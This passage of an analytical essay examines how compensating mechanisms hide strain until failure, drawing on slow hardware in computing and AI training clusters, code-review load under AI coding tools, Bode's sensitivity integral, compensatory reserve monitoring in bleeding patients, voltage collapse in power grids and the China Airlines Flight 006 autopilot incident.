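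This penalty disappears if a request needs only one server. The chance that its answer passes through a faulty switch is 1% with either ten or 40 switches, because each of the 40 handles a smaller share of the traffic. So the finding that redundancy hurts applies only to faults that the network doesn't route around, in services where one request waits for many machines.

The system compensates by resending the lost packets, which keeps the data correct but turns the fault into delay. According to StorageMojo, the paper also warns that undetected gray failures tend to accumulate and put stress on the healthy parts of the system, which can lead to a major outage.

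### Hardware that runs slow without stopping

Gunawi and colleagues gathered 101 reports of hardware that kept working at well below its normal speed, from 12 companies, universities and national laboratories. The reports cover every major type of hardware. Engineers wrote most of them from memory, and the study counted each cause once per institution however often it had occurred, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which studies silent failures in software that runs AI agents, notes that the collection later grew to 114 reports.

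Many of the slow components were compensating for faults. As flash storage chips wear out, the controller has to read the same data several times at different voltages. Memory corrects flipped bits, and disk software rereads data to check it. Gunawi and colleagues consider this acceptable while errors are rare. When errors become frequent, the device's normal speed drops because it is constantly correcting them, and they recommend that manufacturers make the device explicitly signal the problem at that point. In this report's terms, a correction count is a control effort, and most of the devices did not report it.

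One slow part can also hold up a lot of healthy equipment. In an experiment from Gunawi and colleagues' slides, a single slow network card cut the throughput of a 30-machine cluster from about 170 jobs an hour to one. Tasks waiting for data from the slow machine kept their places on healthy machines until no places were left for new work. The cluster's average network speed would have fallen by only about 3%.

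Finding the cause took days or longer in at least 41% of the reports, including months in 17%. The time was unknown in another 45%. A slow machine is less obvious than a stopped one, so engineers may instead investigate whatever is waiting for it.

Later studies have relied on measurements rather than recollections. In *One-Size-Fits-None*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) slowed one machine at a time in six widely used distributed systems. A network delay of one millisecond reduced throughput by more than a quarter in some systems, while others needed a delay of 100 milliseconds to lose that much. Most of the systems had a narrow "danger zone" in which a slightly worse fault did far more damage, leaving little room for early warning.

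Sometimes a milder fault did more harm. In etcd, a data store in which one machine acts as leader, throughput improved when Lu and colleagues made the leader lose more packets. The heavier loss interrupted the regular signals that show the leader is running, so the other machines elected a new leader. With lighter loss, the signals still got through and the slow leader stayed in place. This is good evidence for Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously.

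Lu and colleagues also found that the same fault reduced throughput by a larger percentage on faster machines. A ten-millisecond delay reduced etcd's throughput by 7% with one processor core per machine and by 72% with five. This is mostly because a request took about 74 milliseconds on the small machines and ten on the large ones, so the delay lengthened the first time only slightly but doubled the second. If throughput is inversely proportional to request time, the larger machines with the fault still did about twice as much work as the smaller ones without it. An evaluator who compared only the percentages might choose the slower system.

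Any one hardware part is unlikely to be slow. Lu and colleagues cite a study of 248,000 drives at Alibaba that found 304 slow ones in ten months. But AI training makes thousands of processors wait for each other at every step, so a few slow ones, known as stragglers, can hold up all the rest. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 large training jobs at ByteDance and found that stragglers made 42.5% of them at least 10% slower. Software that divided the work unevenly, so that some processors always had more to do, was a more common cause than failing hardware, which played no significant part.

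In synchronised training, comparing the processors' step times also fails to reveal the slow one, because the others wait for it and so they all finish each step at about the same time. Lin and colleagues therefore had to separate work from waiting. They timed each exchange of data only from the moment the last participant was ready, which excluded the time the others spent idle. They then simulated the whole job with every operation at its typical duration and compared the result with the actual run.

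Ordinary health checks are poor at detecting this kind of problem. *Guard* (2026) describes a system for training clusters, where standard tests mainly checked that the hardware worked correctly and often missed slow machines. After the operators also began screening machines for speed, run-to-run variation in step time fell from 20% to 1%.

### People who fill the gaps

People who compensate often leave no record, whereas a slow disk has a speed that somebody could measure. One reason is what Woods calls the *law of fluency*, that people who are well adapted to their work do it so smoothly that others don't see the difficulty. For example, a control-room operator who prevents three alarms in a shift has an uneventful log. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) adds that designers don't see the complications that staff have worked around, so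 they blame human error when a workaround eventually fails. These "laws" are generalisations from observing people at work. They explain why evidence of strain may be missing, but missing evidence doesn't prove strain, since an uneventful log may just come from an easy shift.

In software development, AI tools have made code much easier to write than to check. Before a change enters a shared program, another developer usually reviews it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's open-source projects around the 2021 preview release of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. It compares projects in the programming languages Copilot initially supported with projects in other languages. Total output rose in the supported projects, mostly because of less experienced contributors. The most experienced developers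 reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer code changes. A manager who followed only total output would have seen the improvement but not the extra reviewing.

The two figures for experienced developers are hard to reconcile. If each review and each change took as long as before, 6.5% more reviewing would use up 19% of developers' coding time only if they already spent three times as long reviewing as coding. Reviews may have become longer, because contributions also needed 2.4% more rework, or the developers may have had other reasons to write less code. The 2021 tool was far weaker than current ones, which can write whole features.

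*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational company and a later survey of 2,590 in July and August 2026. The interviewees had experience of AI in code review, and most had heavy review loads. Among survey respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Reviewing left 56% more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee mentioned needing to merge three changes a week, and another complained that managers expected faster coding while the time for review was "not factored into anything".

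This is close to direct observation of displacement to people, although it relies on developers' self-reports, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers. The survey also didn't show everything getting worse. Respondents said authors ignored their comments less often than before, and the survey detected no significant change in how often authors left problems they should have caught themselves.

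An obvious remedy is to let AI do the reviewing as well. Most respondents who used it believed it made their reviews better and faster, but Newman and colleagues found that users had slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that AI reviewers did reduce the load on maintainers of open-source projects. But contributions rose for a few months and then fell below those of comparable projects, and more of the proposed changes failed. Some of the burden may therefore have moved from maintainers to contributors, and to a later date.

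The *law of stretched systems*, as Woods calls it in his 2002 paper, may explain why better tools bring so little relief. Organisations use each improvement to do more work at a higher pace, until the system is at capacity again. If AI halves the time for a review and the number of changes doubles, reviewers are as busy as before. Their stress comes from a decision about how to use the time saved, rather than from displacement of the old fault, and managers could have decided differently.

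### Is stress conserved?

Compensation moved stress around in these cases, but it may sometimes remove stress as well. Woods quotes two military analysts who came close to saying that stress only moves, and who wrote that new technology in combat simply altered "the pattern of human stress". A theorem in control theory seems to support the idea that stress never goes away.

The theorem concerns the sensitivity function *S*, the share of a disturbance that remains in the output when a controller is running. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, showed that under certain conditions

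∫ ln|*S*(ω)| dω = 0,

where the integral covers all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where control reduces a disturbance and positive where control amplifies it, so the two areas must cancel. Suppose that a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size over a band of frequencies one unit wide. The logarithm of ten is 2.3, so the controller has to pay back an area of 2.3 elsewhere. It could amplify disturbances by 10% over a band 24 units wide, or double them over a band 3.3 units wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, quote the control engineer Gunter Stein's name for it, "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

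Emami-Naeini and de Roover set out the conditions. The system must be linear, its properties must not change with time, and it must be stable with the controller running. The loop gain must fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency (it must have at least two more poles than zeros). Neither the plant nor the controller may be unstable by itself. If either is, the integral is positive, and amplification has to outweigh reduction. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) demonstrates the effect with a familiar unstable system, a stick balanced upright on a hand.

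If the loop gain falls off more slowly, the controller can remove more than it adds. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an example with a loop gain of (*s* + 1)/*s*², which falls only in inverse proportion to frequency, and the integral is −π/2. The heated room is an even simpler case if the room takes some time to warm up but the thermometer and the boiler respond instantly. Under the proportional controller with a loop gain of 4, *S* is one-fifth for slow disturbances and rises towards 1 for fast ones without ever exceeding it, so the controller amplifies no disturbance. A real thermometer responds with a lag, which makes the loop gain fall off faster. The theorem then applies again, so most practical loops do face the trade-off.

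Within a control loop, an evaluator can rely on the theorem. If an engineer has retuned the reactor's controller to suppress slow changes better, some faster fluctuations have probably become worse, so it makes sense to look for them. The theorem stops applying when the valve is fully open, because the system is no longer linear.

It also doesn't cover the movement of stress between parts, customers or people. The balanced quantity is the logarithm of one output's sensitivity, added up over frequencies. This doesn't measure harm, so harm can fall even in a loop that meets every condition. For example, outdoor temperature changes over hours, and the weather contains hardly any disturbances that come and go within a minute. If a heating controller removes most of the effect of the slow changes and amplifies the fast disturbances, the occupants are better off.

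A physical load is sometimes conserved in a stricter sense. In the room with the open window, the boiler has to supply all the heat that escapes, whatever the controller does. But the damage from a load depends on where it falls. Six extra minutes of firing an hour matter little for a boiler that already runs 24 minutes an hour, but they use up the entire margin of one that runs 54. Moving load from a strained part to one with plenty of spare capacity therefore reduces the total damage, and this is a large part of the purpose of good compensation.

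Several of the computing records include this less demanding kind of compensation. In Lablup's cluster, the software could automatically restart failed training runs. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours with manual recovery, and four of 12 automatic sequences succeeded, against one in eight manual recoveries. The sample is small, and restarting didn't help with faults that needed a repair, but automation reduced both downtime and the operators' work. Retries can themselves cause overload, however. Lu and colleagues wrote a small software library that adapts a system's response to slow machines as conditions change. In the two systems where they tried it, the library reduced performance loss by an average of 65% compared with fixed thresholds, and it used few resources.

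Xiong and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of when a system can no longer absorb faults without slowing down. Azure's GPUs have spare rows of memory, and the hardware switches to a spare when a row begins to produce errors. Like the spare disk, this is mostly redundancy. Only 5.6% of servers that had remapped between one and ten correctable errors ran customers' workloads more slowly, compared with 83.3% of those that had remapped more than ten.

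## Reserve: how much compensation is left

The reserve of spare memory rows in Azure's GPUs is easy to track because the hardware can count how many it has used, but most reserves have no such counter. If *D* is the present disturbance and *D*\* is the level at which compensation would fail with everything else unchanged, the reserve is *D*\* − *D*, or 1 − *D*/*D*\* as a fraction of *D*\*.

Two systems can have the same reading, control effort and manufacturer's rating but very different reserves. For example, two heated rooms with the windows shut are both at 20°C when it is 0°C outside. Both boilers fire for 24 minutes in each hour and are rated for 60, but one has a worn part that makes it overheat and cut out after 30 minutes. The healthy boiler can hold 20°C until the outside air falls to −30°C, and the worn one only until −5°C. The thermometer, the firing log and the manual don't show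 this difference. Finding the worn boiler's real limit usually means pushing it there or finding some other sign of wear.

Medicine has studied this problem longer than most fields, mainly in patients who are bleeding. Gabbay, Fein and Drescher (2026), in *Cardiovascular reserve as an integrative physiological construct*, describe the reserve of the heart and blood vessels as the balance between the most they could do and what the body now demands of them. Blood loss and heart failure shrink this reserve by lowering the maximum, while exercise, heat and infection shrink it by raising the demand. Gabbay and colleagues acknowledge that the reserve has no agreed definition and no gold-standard measure.

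### How a bleeding body holds its blood pressure

Blood pressure is roughly the flow of blood from the heart multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. Bleeding reduces the flow because less blood returns to the heart, so each beat pumps less. Stretch sensors in the arteries then send fewer signals to the brain, which makes the heart beat faster and harder and narrows many of the smaller vessels.

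Suppose a heart pumps 70 millilitres per beat at 70 beats a minute, or 4.9 litres a minute. After some bleeding, it pumps only 45 millilitres per beat. If it speeds up to 90 beats a minute, the flow is about 4.05 litres a minute. If the blood vessels also narrow enough to raise resistance by 21%, blood pressure returns to its original level. A blood pressure cuff would then show no change, although the tissues are getting 17% less blood.

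Blood vessels narrow mostly in the skin, resting muscles and gut, which protects blood flow to the brain and heart. Tissues also extract more oxygen from the blood they receive (Bedolla, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023, *An Explainable Machine-Learning Model for Compensatory Reserve Measurement*). Physicians call the result compensated shock, in which some tissues have too little blood flow for their needs but blood pressure is still normal.

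Blood pressure falls late because a faster heartbeat and narrower vessels make up for the missing blood until they can no longer do so fully. Gabbay and colleagues cite a review of haemorrhagic shock in which pressure could stay normal until a patient had lost more than 30% of their blood, about a litre and a half in an average adult. Gonzalez, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Wearable Photoplethysmography-Based Sensor for Compensatory Reserve Measurement Monitoring*, give a range of 15–30% for vital signs in general. The range is wide partly because people differ and partly because the pulse usually changes before the pressure does.

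The pulse is often the better guide because it is a control effort, but pain and fear also raise it, and drugs such as beta blockers hold it down. A frightened patient with a sprained wrist and a bleeding patient on beta blockers could easily have the same pulse.

### Patients who look stable

Hidden poor blood flow is common among injured older people. *A retrospective analysis of geriatric trauma patients* (Salottolo, Mains and colleagues, 2013) examined the records of 1,987 patients aged 65 or over at a Colorado trauma centre. The hospital had measured lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, in 1,498 of them. Of these, 300 (20%) had high lactate but a normal pulse and blood pressure. About 10.7% of this group died in hospital, compared with 3.7% of patients with no sign of circulatory trouble. After adjustment for age, head injury and overall severity, the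 odds of death were still about twice as high in the group with hidden poor blood flow.

"Normal" here included any pulse up to 120 and any systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure figures) of 90 or more. A stricter definition would have left fewer hidden cases. Even at the best cut-off, lactate was high in only 53% of the patients who died. But vital signs were abnormal in only 15% of those patients, so relying on vital signs alone would have missed many more of them.

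A simpler sign comes from the skin, one of the first places to lose blood flow. A doctor presses on the patient's chest until the skin turns pale, then times how long the colour takes to return. *Association of central capillary refill time with mortality in adult trauma patients* (Jegerlehner, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analysed this measurement in 19,054 patients from an international drug trial. Among patients not in shock, those whose colour took three to four seconds to return had 1.78 times the odds of dying within 28 days of those whose colour returned in two seconds or less. For those who took five seconds or more, the odds were 2.69 times as high.

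Jegerlehner and colleagues describe these patients as having a normal pulse and blood pressure, but this is doubtful. They define shock as low pressure together with a fast pulse, so a "no shock" group could include patients with only one of the two. The median systolic pressure in the whole sample was 96, below their threshold for normal. Head injury was the most common cause of death, and slow refill may partly reflect how badly hurt a patient was overall.

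In *Alterations in tissue oxygen saturation measured by near-infrared spectroscopy in trauma patients*, Campos-Serra, Mesquida and colleagues (2022) tried putting a small extra load on the system. Eight hours after admission to a Spanish hospital, 17 of their severely injured patients appeared stable, but five of them needed more blood, drugs to raise their blood pressure or surgery within the next two days. At eight hours, these five had an average pulse of 82 and a systolic pressure of 115, compared with 80 and 118 in the others. Lactate and the resting oxygen level in the forearm muscle did not distinguish them either.

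The researchers then inflated a cuff on the upper arm for three minutes to stop the blood flow. Muscle oxygen fell by 48 percentage points in the five patients with hidden shock and by 23 points in the other 12. Five patients are too few to establish a clinical test, particularly when the researchers compared more than a dozen measurements. But the approach makes sense, because a resting measurement shows how well the arm is supplied now, and inflating the cuff shows what happens when the supply gets worse. Engineers do something similar when they increase the load on software.

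### Simulating blood loss with a vacuum chamber

Researchers at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research study reserve using lower-body negative pressure, because measuring it directly would mean bleeding people until they collapsed. A volunteer lies down with their legs in a chamber sealed at the waist, and a pump lowers the air pressure inside. This draws blood into the legs and away from the heart and brain. The suction starts at 15 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the unit of blood pressure) and increases every five minutes to 30, 45 and 60, then in steps of ten up to 100. The operators stop when the volunteer feels faint or systolic pressure drops below 80 mmHg, and releasing the vacuum sends the blood back at once.

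Convertino, Snider and colleagues (2023), in *Verification and Validation of Lower Body Negative Pressure*, estimate that suction of 30, 60 and 90 mmHg corresponds to losing about 450, 1,000 and 1,600 millilitres of blood. Part of their evidence comes from baboons. Researchers removed up to a quarter of each animal's blood and, four weeks later, put the same animals in a suction chamber. Pulse, blood pressure and blood flow were statistically indistinguishable in the two experiments. The researchers had set the suction to match the pressure in the veins near the heart, so only the agreement on the other measurements counts as evidence.

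The experiment gives each volunteer a personal collapse point, from which researchers calculate

compensatory reserve = 1 − (present suction / suction at which this person collapses).

At 30 mmHg of suction, a person who collapses at 60 mmHg has a reserve of 50%, and a person who collapses at 90 mmHg has 67%, even though both have had the same amount of blood drawn away. Because reserve here is a share, the percentages don't show how much more blood each person could lose. On the estimates above, the first could lose about 550 millilitres more and the second about 1,150.

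Ambulance crews don't know a patient's collapse point, so researchers train machine-learning models to estimate the reserve from the shape of the pulse wave. Each wave combines blood pushed out by the heart with a reflection from vessels further away, so its shape changes as the heart pumps less per beat and the vessels narrow. Researchers train the model on a few seconds of pulse wave paired with the reserve calculated from the formula. Once trained, the model needs only the pulse wave, which a finger clip can supply. The Army developed one version of the method, the compensatory reserve measurement (CRM). Another version, the compensatory reserve index (CRI), is a commercial device cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

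### Comparison with ordinary vital signs

A test's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Youden's *J* is the sum of the two minus one, so it is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. *Wearable Sensors Incorporating Compensatory Reserve Measurement for Advancing Physiological Monitoring* (Convertino, Schauer and colleagues, 2020) compiles these figures for predicting collapse in the chamber experiments. The values of *J* below are calculated from the other two columns because the published ones omit the minus signs.

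| Measurement | Sensitivity | Specificity | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.80 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| Heart rate | 0.80 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Blood pumped per beat | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Muscle oxygen | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Variation in pulse strength | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Compensatory reserve | 0.84–0.87 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.62–0.73 |

Heart rate has almost no specificity because it rises in nearly everyone whose blood has pooled in their legs, whether or not they are close to fainting. The two boilers presented the same problem, since how hard they were working was not enough on its own to show their limit.

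The table probably exaggerates CRM's advantage. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the alarm threshold, and a *J* below zero suggests a badly chosen threshold as much as a bad measurement. A fairer comparison uses the area under the curve (AUC), which covers all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the test ranks a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In Convertino and colleagues' 2023 paper, CRM had an AUC of 0.94 across 191 volunteers, against 0.81 for systolic pressure and 0.73 for heart rate. The shock index, a much older measure, is heart rate divided by systolic pressure. In another experiment that Gabbay and colleagues list, with 172 volunteers, it had an AUC of 0.91, against 0.95 for CRM. CRM still did better, but most of the improvement over either vital sign alone came from combining two numbers that every ambulance already has.

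### Two devices, twenty volunteers and no false-alarm rate

In *Real-Time Comparison of Machine Learning-Enabled Devices for Measuring Compensatory Reserve Status*, Bedolla, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) put both devices on 20 healthy volunteers in the chamber. In the published results from July, a straight line relating the two sets of readings accounted for 86% of the variation (*R*² = 0.859), and on average they differed by only 0.13 percentage points. CRM gave an average of 20.5 minutes' warning before the experiment ended, and CRI gave 17.9 minutes.

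Individual readings agreed much less well. The 95% limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences, ran from −20 to +20 points. *Experimental evaluation of a real-time implementation of compensatory reserve measurement* (Ortiz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that is green above 70% and red below 40%. With those thresholds, if one device reads 55%, the other could plausibly show red or green. Bedolla and colleagues accept that nobody should base a triage decision on a single reading, and recommend following the trend.

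The warning times do come from a trend, since the alarm sounds when the estimated reserve drops by at least 15 points within five minutes. But the suction typically went up to 70 mmHg, which takes 20 to 25 minutes, so a 20-minute warning means the alarm usually sounded within about five minutes of the pump starting. The formula would predict this, because for somebody who collapses at 70 mmHg, the first 15 mmHg of suction reduces the calculated reserve by 21 points, enough to trigger the alarm. At that point the device has detected a shift of perhaps 200 millilitres of blood, less than half a blood donation. Detecting such a small shift is a real achievement, but the length of the warning mostly reflects how slowly the experimenters increased the suction.

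The study reports no false-alarm rate and could hardly have measured one, because it had no control group who lay in the chamber with the pump off. Standing up moves several hundred millilitres of blood into the legs, so an alarm this sensitive might sound when healthy people get out of bed. Even the good specificity in the earlier table could produce many false alarms. In *Validating clinical threshold values for a dashboard view*, 32 of 285 injured patients had haemorrhage. A test with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.82 would flag about 27 of the 32, along with about 46 of the other 253.

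Ortiz and colleagues applied the trend alarm to CRM and to two ordinary vital signs in 20 volunteers. It gave an average warning of 18.3 minutes with CRM, 6.5 with heart rate and 3.7 with average blood pressure. The comparison favored CRM because they had chosen the alarm's 15-point rule after looking at some of the CRM data. Waiting for the display to turn red gave only 6.6 minutes of warning. The red zone had a specificity of 99% but a sensitivity of 60%, so the display often stayed yellow when the calculated reserve was already below 40%.

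### From volunteers to patients

The formula requires a collapse point, which nobody knows until the person has collapsed. The developers can argue that the pulse wave contains enough information to estimate it. Bedolla and colleagues tested this in 2023 on people whose data had not been used to build the model. The typical error was about 17 points on the 100-point scale, and the estimates were worst for the people who collapsed earliest, for whom a doctor would most want a reliable number. A person's collapse point seems fairly stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 between repeated chamber tests up to a year apart. However, these correlations come from groups of only 7 to 11 people.

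Agreement between the two devices does little to answer the objection. Both were trained on data from chamber experiments at the same Army institute, with the same formula as the right answer, so any mistake in the formula would affect both. Some of the 20 volunteers may also have been in the training data. The high *R*² is partly a product of the experiment, because almost any two measures that fall steadily as the suction increases will correlate well.

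Unlike injured patients, healthy volunteers have no pain, torn tissue or clotting problems, and they lie still. Gonzalez and colleagues tested a soft patch that soldiers could wear and found that, even in the laboratory, how well it worked depended heavily on its position. On the back of the upper arm, it followed the trend but gave inaccurate values, and on the collarbone it performed poorly.

Gabbay and colleagues describe two of the most relevant studies of real patients, which produced conflicting results. Johnson and colleagues followed 89 patients at one trauma centre and found that CRI predicted who would need a life-saving intervention for bleeding with an AUC of 0.83, against 0.62 for systolic pressure. Latimer and colleagues measured CRI in 696 injured patients on their way to hospital, of whom 21% had haemorrhagic shock. CRI's AUC was 0.65, worse than the shock index at 0.72 and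 systolic pressure at 0.74, which an ambulance crew can measure with a cuff. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Diagnostics Using Photoplethysmography (PPG)* interprets the larger study more favourably, emphasising, correctly, that patients with lower CRI values were more likely to need an early transfusion.

The larger study deserves somewhat less weight because it counted patients as being in shock if they received blood products, and doctors decide who gets blood partly by looking at blood pressure. This favours blood pressure as a predictor. However, the smaller study also used a treatment decision as its outcome, and blood pressure predicted it badly. Convertino and colleagues' 2023 review of patient studies includes the smaller study (89 patients) but not the larger one (696 patients), which appeared the same year, so the review's uniformly favourable table is out of date. Gabbay invented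 a competing index and has an interest in CRM's weaknesses, but his review concludes that no trial has yet shown that monitoring reserve with either index improves what happens to patients.

Compensatory reserve is probably a sound concept, and the pulse wave probably contains some information about it. But the evidence is not good enough to treat a monitor's reading as a measure of how close a patient is to collapse.

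### When oxygen treatment hides failing breathing

Sometimes the treatment itself hides the strain. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Nurses often use it to watch patients who have had strong painkillers, which can slow breathing. The oximeter doesn't measure carbon dioxide, which breathing also has to remove.

At sea level, the oxygen pressure in the lungs is approximately

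713 × (share of oxygen in the air) − 1.25 × (carbon dioxide pressure),

with pressures in mmHg. A healthy person breathing room air, which is 21% oxygen, has a carbon dioxide pressure of about 40, and so an oxygen pressure of about 100. Saturation is then around 97%. Suppose a painkiller halves the amount of fresh air reaching the lungs. Carbon dioxide gradually doubles to 80, and the oxygen pressure drops to 50. Saturation falls well below 90%, and the monitor sounds an alarm.

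If the same patient is breathing 30% oxygen, the oxygen pressure is still about 114 after the carbon dioxide has doubled. Saturation stays near 97%, so no alarm sounds. The patient may be drowsy and their blood increasingly acidic, but the oximeter reading is as good as it was before the painkiller. The stress has moved from oxygen to carbon dioxide, so staff need to count breaths or measure exhaled carbon dioxide to find it.

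Giving oxygen is still worthwhile because it protects the patient's brain and heart from low oxygen and gives staff more time to act. But it increases the patient's reserve against running short of oxygen, not against a build-up of carbon dioxide. A single figure for reserve would hide this difference, so an evaluator always has to ask what the reserve protects against.

### Voltage collapse and reactive power

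Electricity grids have a similar problem, but their collapse point can be calculated in advance. Part of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. It maintains the magnetic fields in motors, transformers and power lines. If too little is available near customers, the voltage there falls. Reactive power can come from generators or from capacitors, which store and release electric charge.

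Consider one long line that delivers power to a city from a distant power station, whose voltage is fixed at 100%. Ignoring the line's resistance, and assuming that the city itself needs no reactive power, the voltage *V* in the city satisfies

*V*² = ½ × (1 + √(1 − *p*²)),

where *p* is the city's demand as a share of the most the line can deliver. Plotting *V* against *p* gives the power–voltage curve. It slopes gently at first, with the voltage at 97% when demand is half the maximum, and then drops more and more steeply. At the maximum, the voltage is 71% and the curve turns back on itself, which is why engineers call this point the nose. Beyond it there is no solution. Drawing more current lowers the voltage so much that the line delivers less power, and the voltage collapses.

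On this curve, low voltage gives some warning. But operators don't want customers to have low voltage, so they switch in capacitors as demand grows. The capacitors raise both the voltage and the maximum power the line can deliver. The table shows what happens if operators always add just enough to hold the voltage at 100%, and all the capacitors are in use once demand reaches 140% of the maximum the line could deliver without them.

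| Demand | Voltage without capacitors | Voltage with capacitors | Capacitors in use | Maximum with those capacitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 100% | 11% | 103% |
| 80% | 89% | 100% | 29% | 109% |
| 100% | 71% | 100% | 47% | 115% |
| 120% | Not possible | 100% | 70% | 125% |
| 140% | Not possible | 100% | 100% | 140% |

The capacitors let the line carry 40% more power. But in the last row, demand has almost no room to grow even though the voltage is perfect. The nose of the curve has moved up from 71% to about 99% of normal voltage, so a low-voltage alarm would sound only as the collapse began. Capacitors are also a poor last defence, because their output is proportional to the square of the voltage. If the voltage drops to 90%, they supply only 81% as much reactive power.

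Tap-changing transformers can hide the problem from customers for a little longer by adjusting their ratio to keep the local voltage steady when the voltage on the main line falls. Without them, a simple electric heater would draw 19% less power at 90% voltage, which would take some load off the line. The transformer restores the heater's demand along with its voltage, and this pushes the line closer to its limit.

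Operators therefore track reactive-power reserve, the reactive power that generators and other equipment could still supply. The reserve has to be close to where the voltage is weak, because reactive power is hard to transmit over long, heavily loaded lines. A generator 500 kilometres away may have a large reserve and still help very little.

The blackout of August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force concluded in its 2004 final report that it was not a voltage collapse in the sense that engineers normally use, although it is often cited as one. Lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, while a software failure had left the local operators without working alarms. The task force did find that the area had little reactive power in reserve, which made it more vulnerable. High imports and air-conditioning demand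 were using up nearly all the reactive power available around Cleveland and Akron that afternoon, and a generator at Eastlake, on Lake Erie, shut itself down when its operator tried to get more reactive power from it than it could produce.

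## Decompensation: what happens when compensation runs out

Bleeding patients and heavily loaded power lines can look normal until shortly before they fail. Woods and Branlat, in their paper on how adaptive systems fail, describe this as a pattern with two phases. First, an automatic response offsets a growing disturbance, and its success partly masks the disturbance from whoever is supervising. Then the response runs out of capacity and the controlled variable collapses, which is the decompensation itself. (Their other two patterns are working at cross-purposes, in which parts of a system each adapt sensibly but harm the whole, and getting stuck in outdated behaviour, in which a system keeps relying on what used to work.)

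A system can run out of capacity without collapsing. When the boiler in the heated room reached its limit at an outside temperature of −5°C, the room temperature fell to 17°C and stayed there. A collapse requires another condition, such as a disturbance that keeps growing, a system that can't settle without control, or the removal of all compensation at once.

A person who takes over from automatic control risks removing the compensation all at once. Engineers call a handover "bumpy" if the control effort jumps. Suppose it is 0°C outside, the window is open, and the owner switches the boiler from the thermostat to a manual dial still set to the usual 24 minutes of firing an hour. The thermostat had been firing the boiler for 54 minutes an hour. The room now cools towards 9°C, and the owner, who has seen 20°C all day, does not know why. Woods and Branlat worry that a supervisor who had no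 warning during the first phase takes over at the worst moment, with little time and no feel for how large a correction is needed. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites experiments by Wickens and Kessel that support part of this concern. People removed from the control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately.

For Woods and Branlat, the key signal is therefore how much of their capacity the controls are using, which is 90% in the room with the open window.

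### China Airlines Flight 006

The best-documented example comes from aviation. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours out of Taipei and about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the flight recorder to reconstruct what followed, and its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the timing almost to the second.

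The aircraft had met light turbulence, and the automatic throttle had pulled all four engines back and then pushed them forward again. Three recovered, but the fourth stuck at low thrust because about four thousandths of an inch of wear in its fuel control kept it from getting enough fuel to accelerate. The engines also supply compressed air to the cabin, and a slow engine ends up supplying most of it. This extra load probably fell on the engine least able to carry it and held it back further. After about a minute and a half, the engine stopped.

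With the thrust uneven, the nose of a 747 swings towards the dead engine and the wing on that side drops. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, the movable panel on the tail, but this autopilot couldn't use it. It could only turn the pilots' control wheel, which moves panels on the wings, and by no more than 22.9°.

| Time | Airspeed (knots) | Wheel turned left | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank |
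|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05, engine still normal | 255 | 0° | 0% | Level |
| 10:12:30, engine stuck at low thrust | 250 | 7° | 31% | 2° left |
| 10:13:05, engine stopped | 243 | 20° | 87% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | About 235 | 22.9° | 100% | 3° left |
| 10:14:33 | 225 | About 22° | At the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50, autopilot off | 221 | 20° and falling | | 64° right |

Between the second and fourth rows, the control effort more than tripled while the bank changed by about one degree. By 10:14, the heading had drifted only about 4°, which the NTSB considered almost imperceptible.

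The falling airspeed was a form of displacement too. At its weight that morning, the aircraft could cruise on three engines at about 37,000 feet, but the automatic system was holding it near 41,000, so it lost speed. This made the roll harder to control, because the force on a wing panel is roughly proportional to the square of airspeed. At 225 knots, the same wheel angle had about 20% less effect than at 251. The NTSB adds that correcting with the wheel alone makes the aircraft slip sideways, which increases drag and slows it further.

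After the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft took 15 seconds to roll from 3° left to level, an average of 0.2° a second. It averaged 0.7° a second over the next 35 seconds and 2.4° a second over the 17 seconds after that. To recover airspeed, the captain disconnected the autopilot so that he could push the nose down faster by hand. Within four seconds the wheel was back in the centre, which removed the autopilot's whole correction. At 10:15:00, the recorder shows the wheel 59° to the right, adding to the roll.

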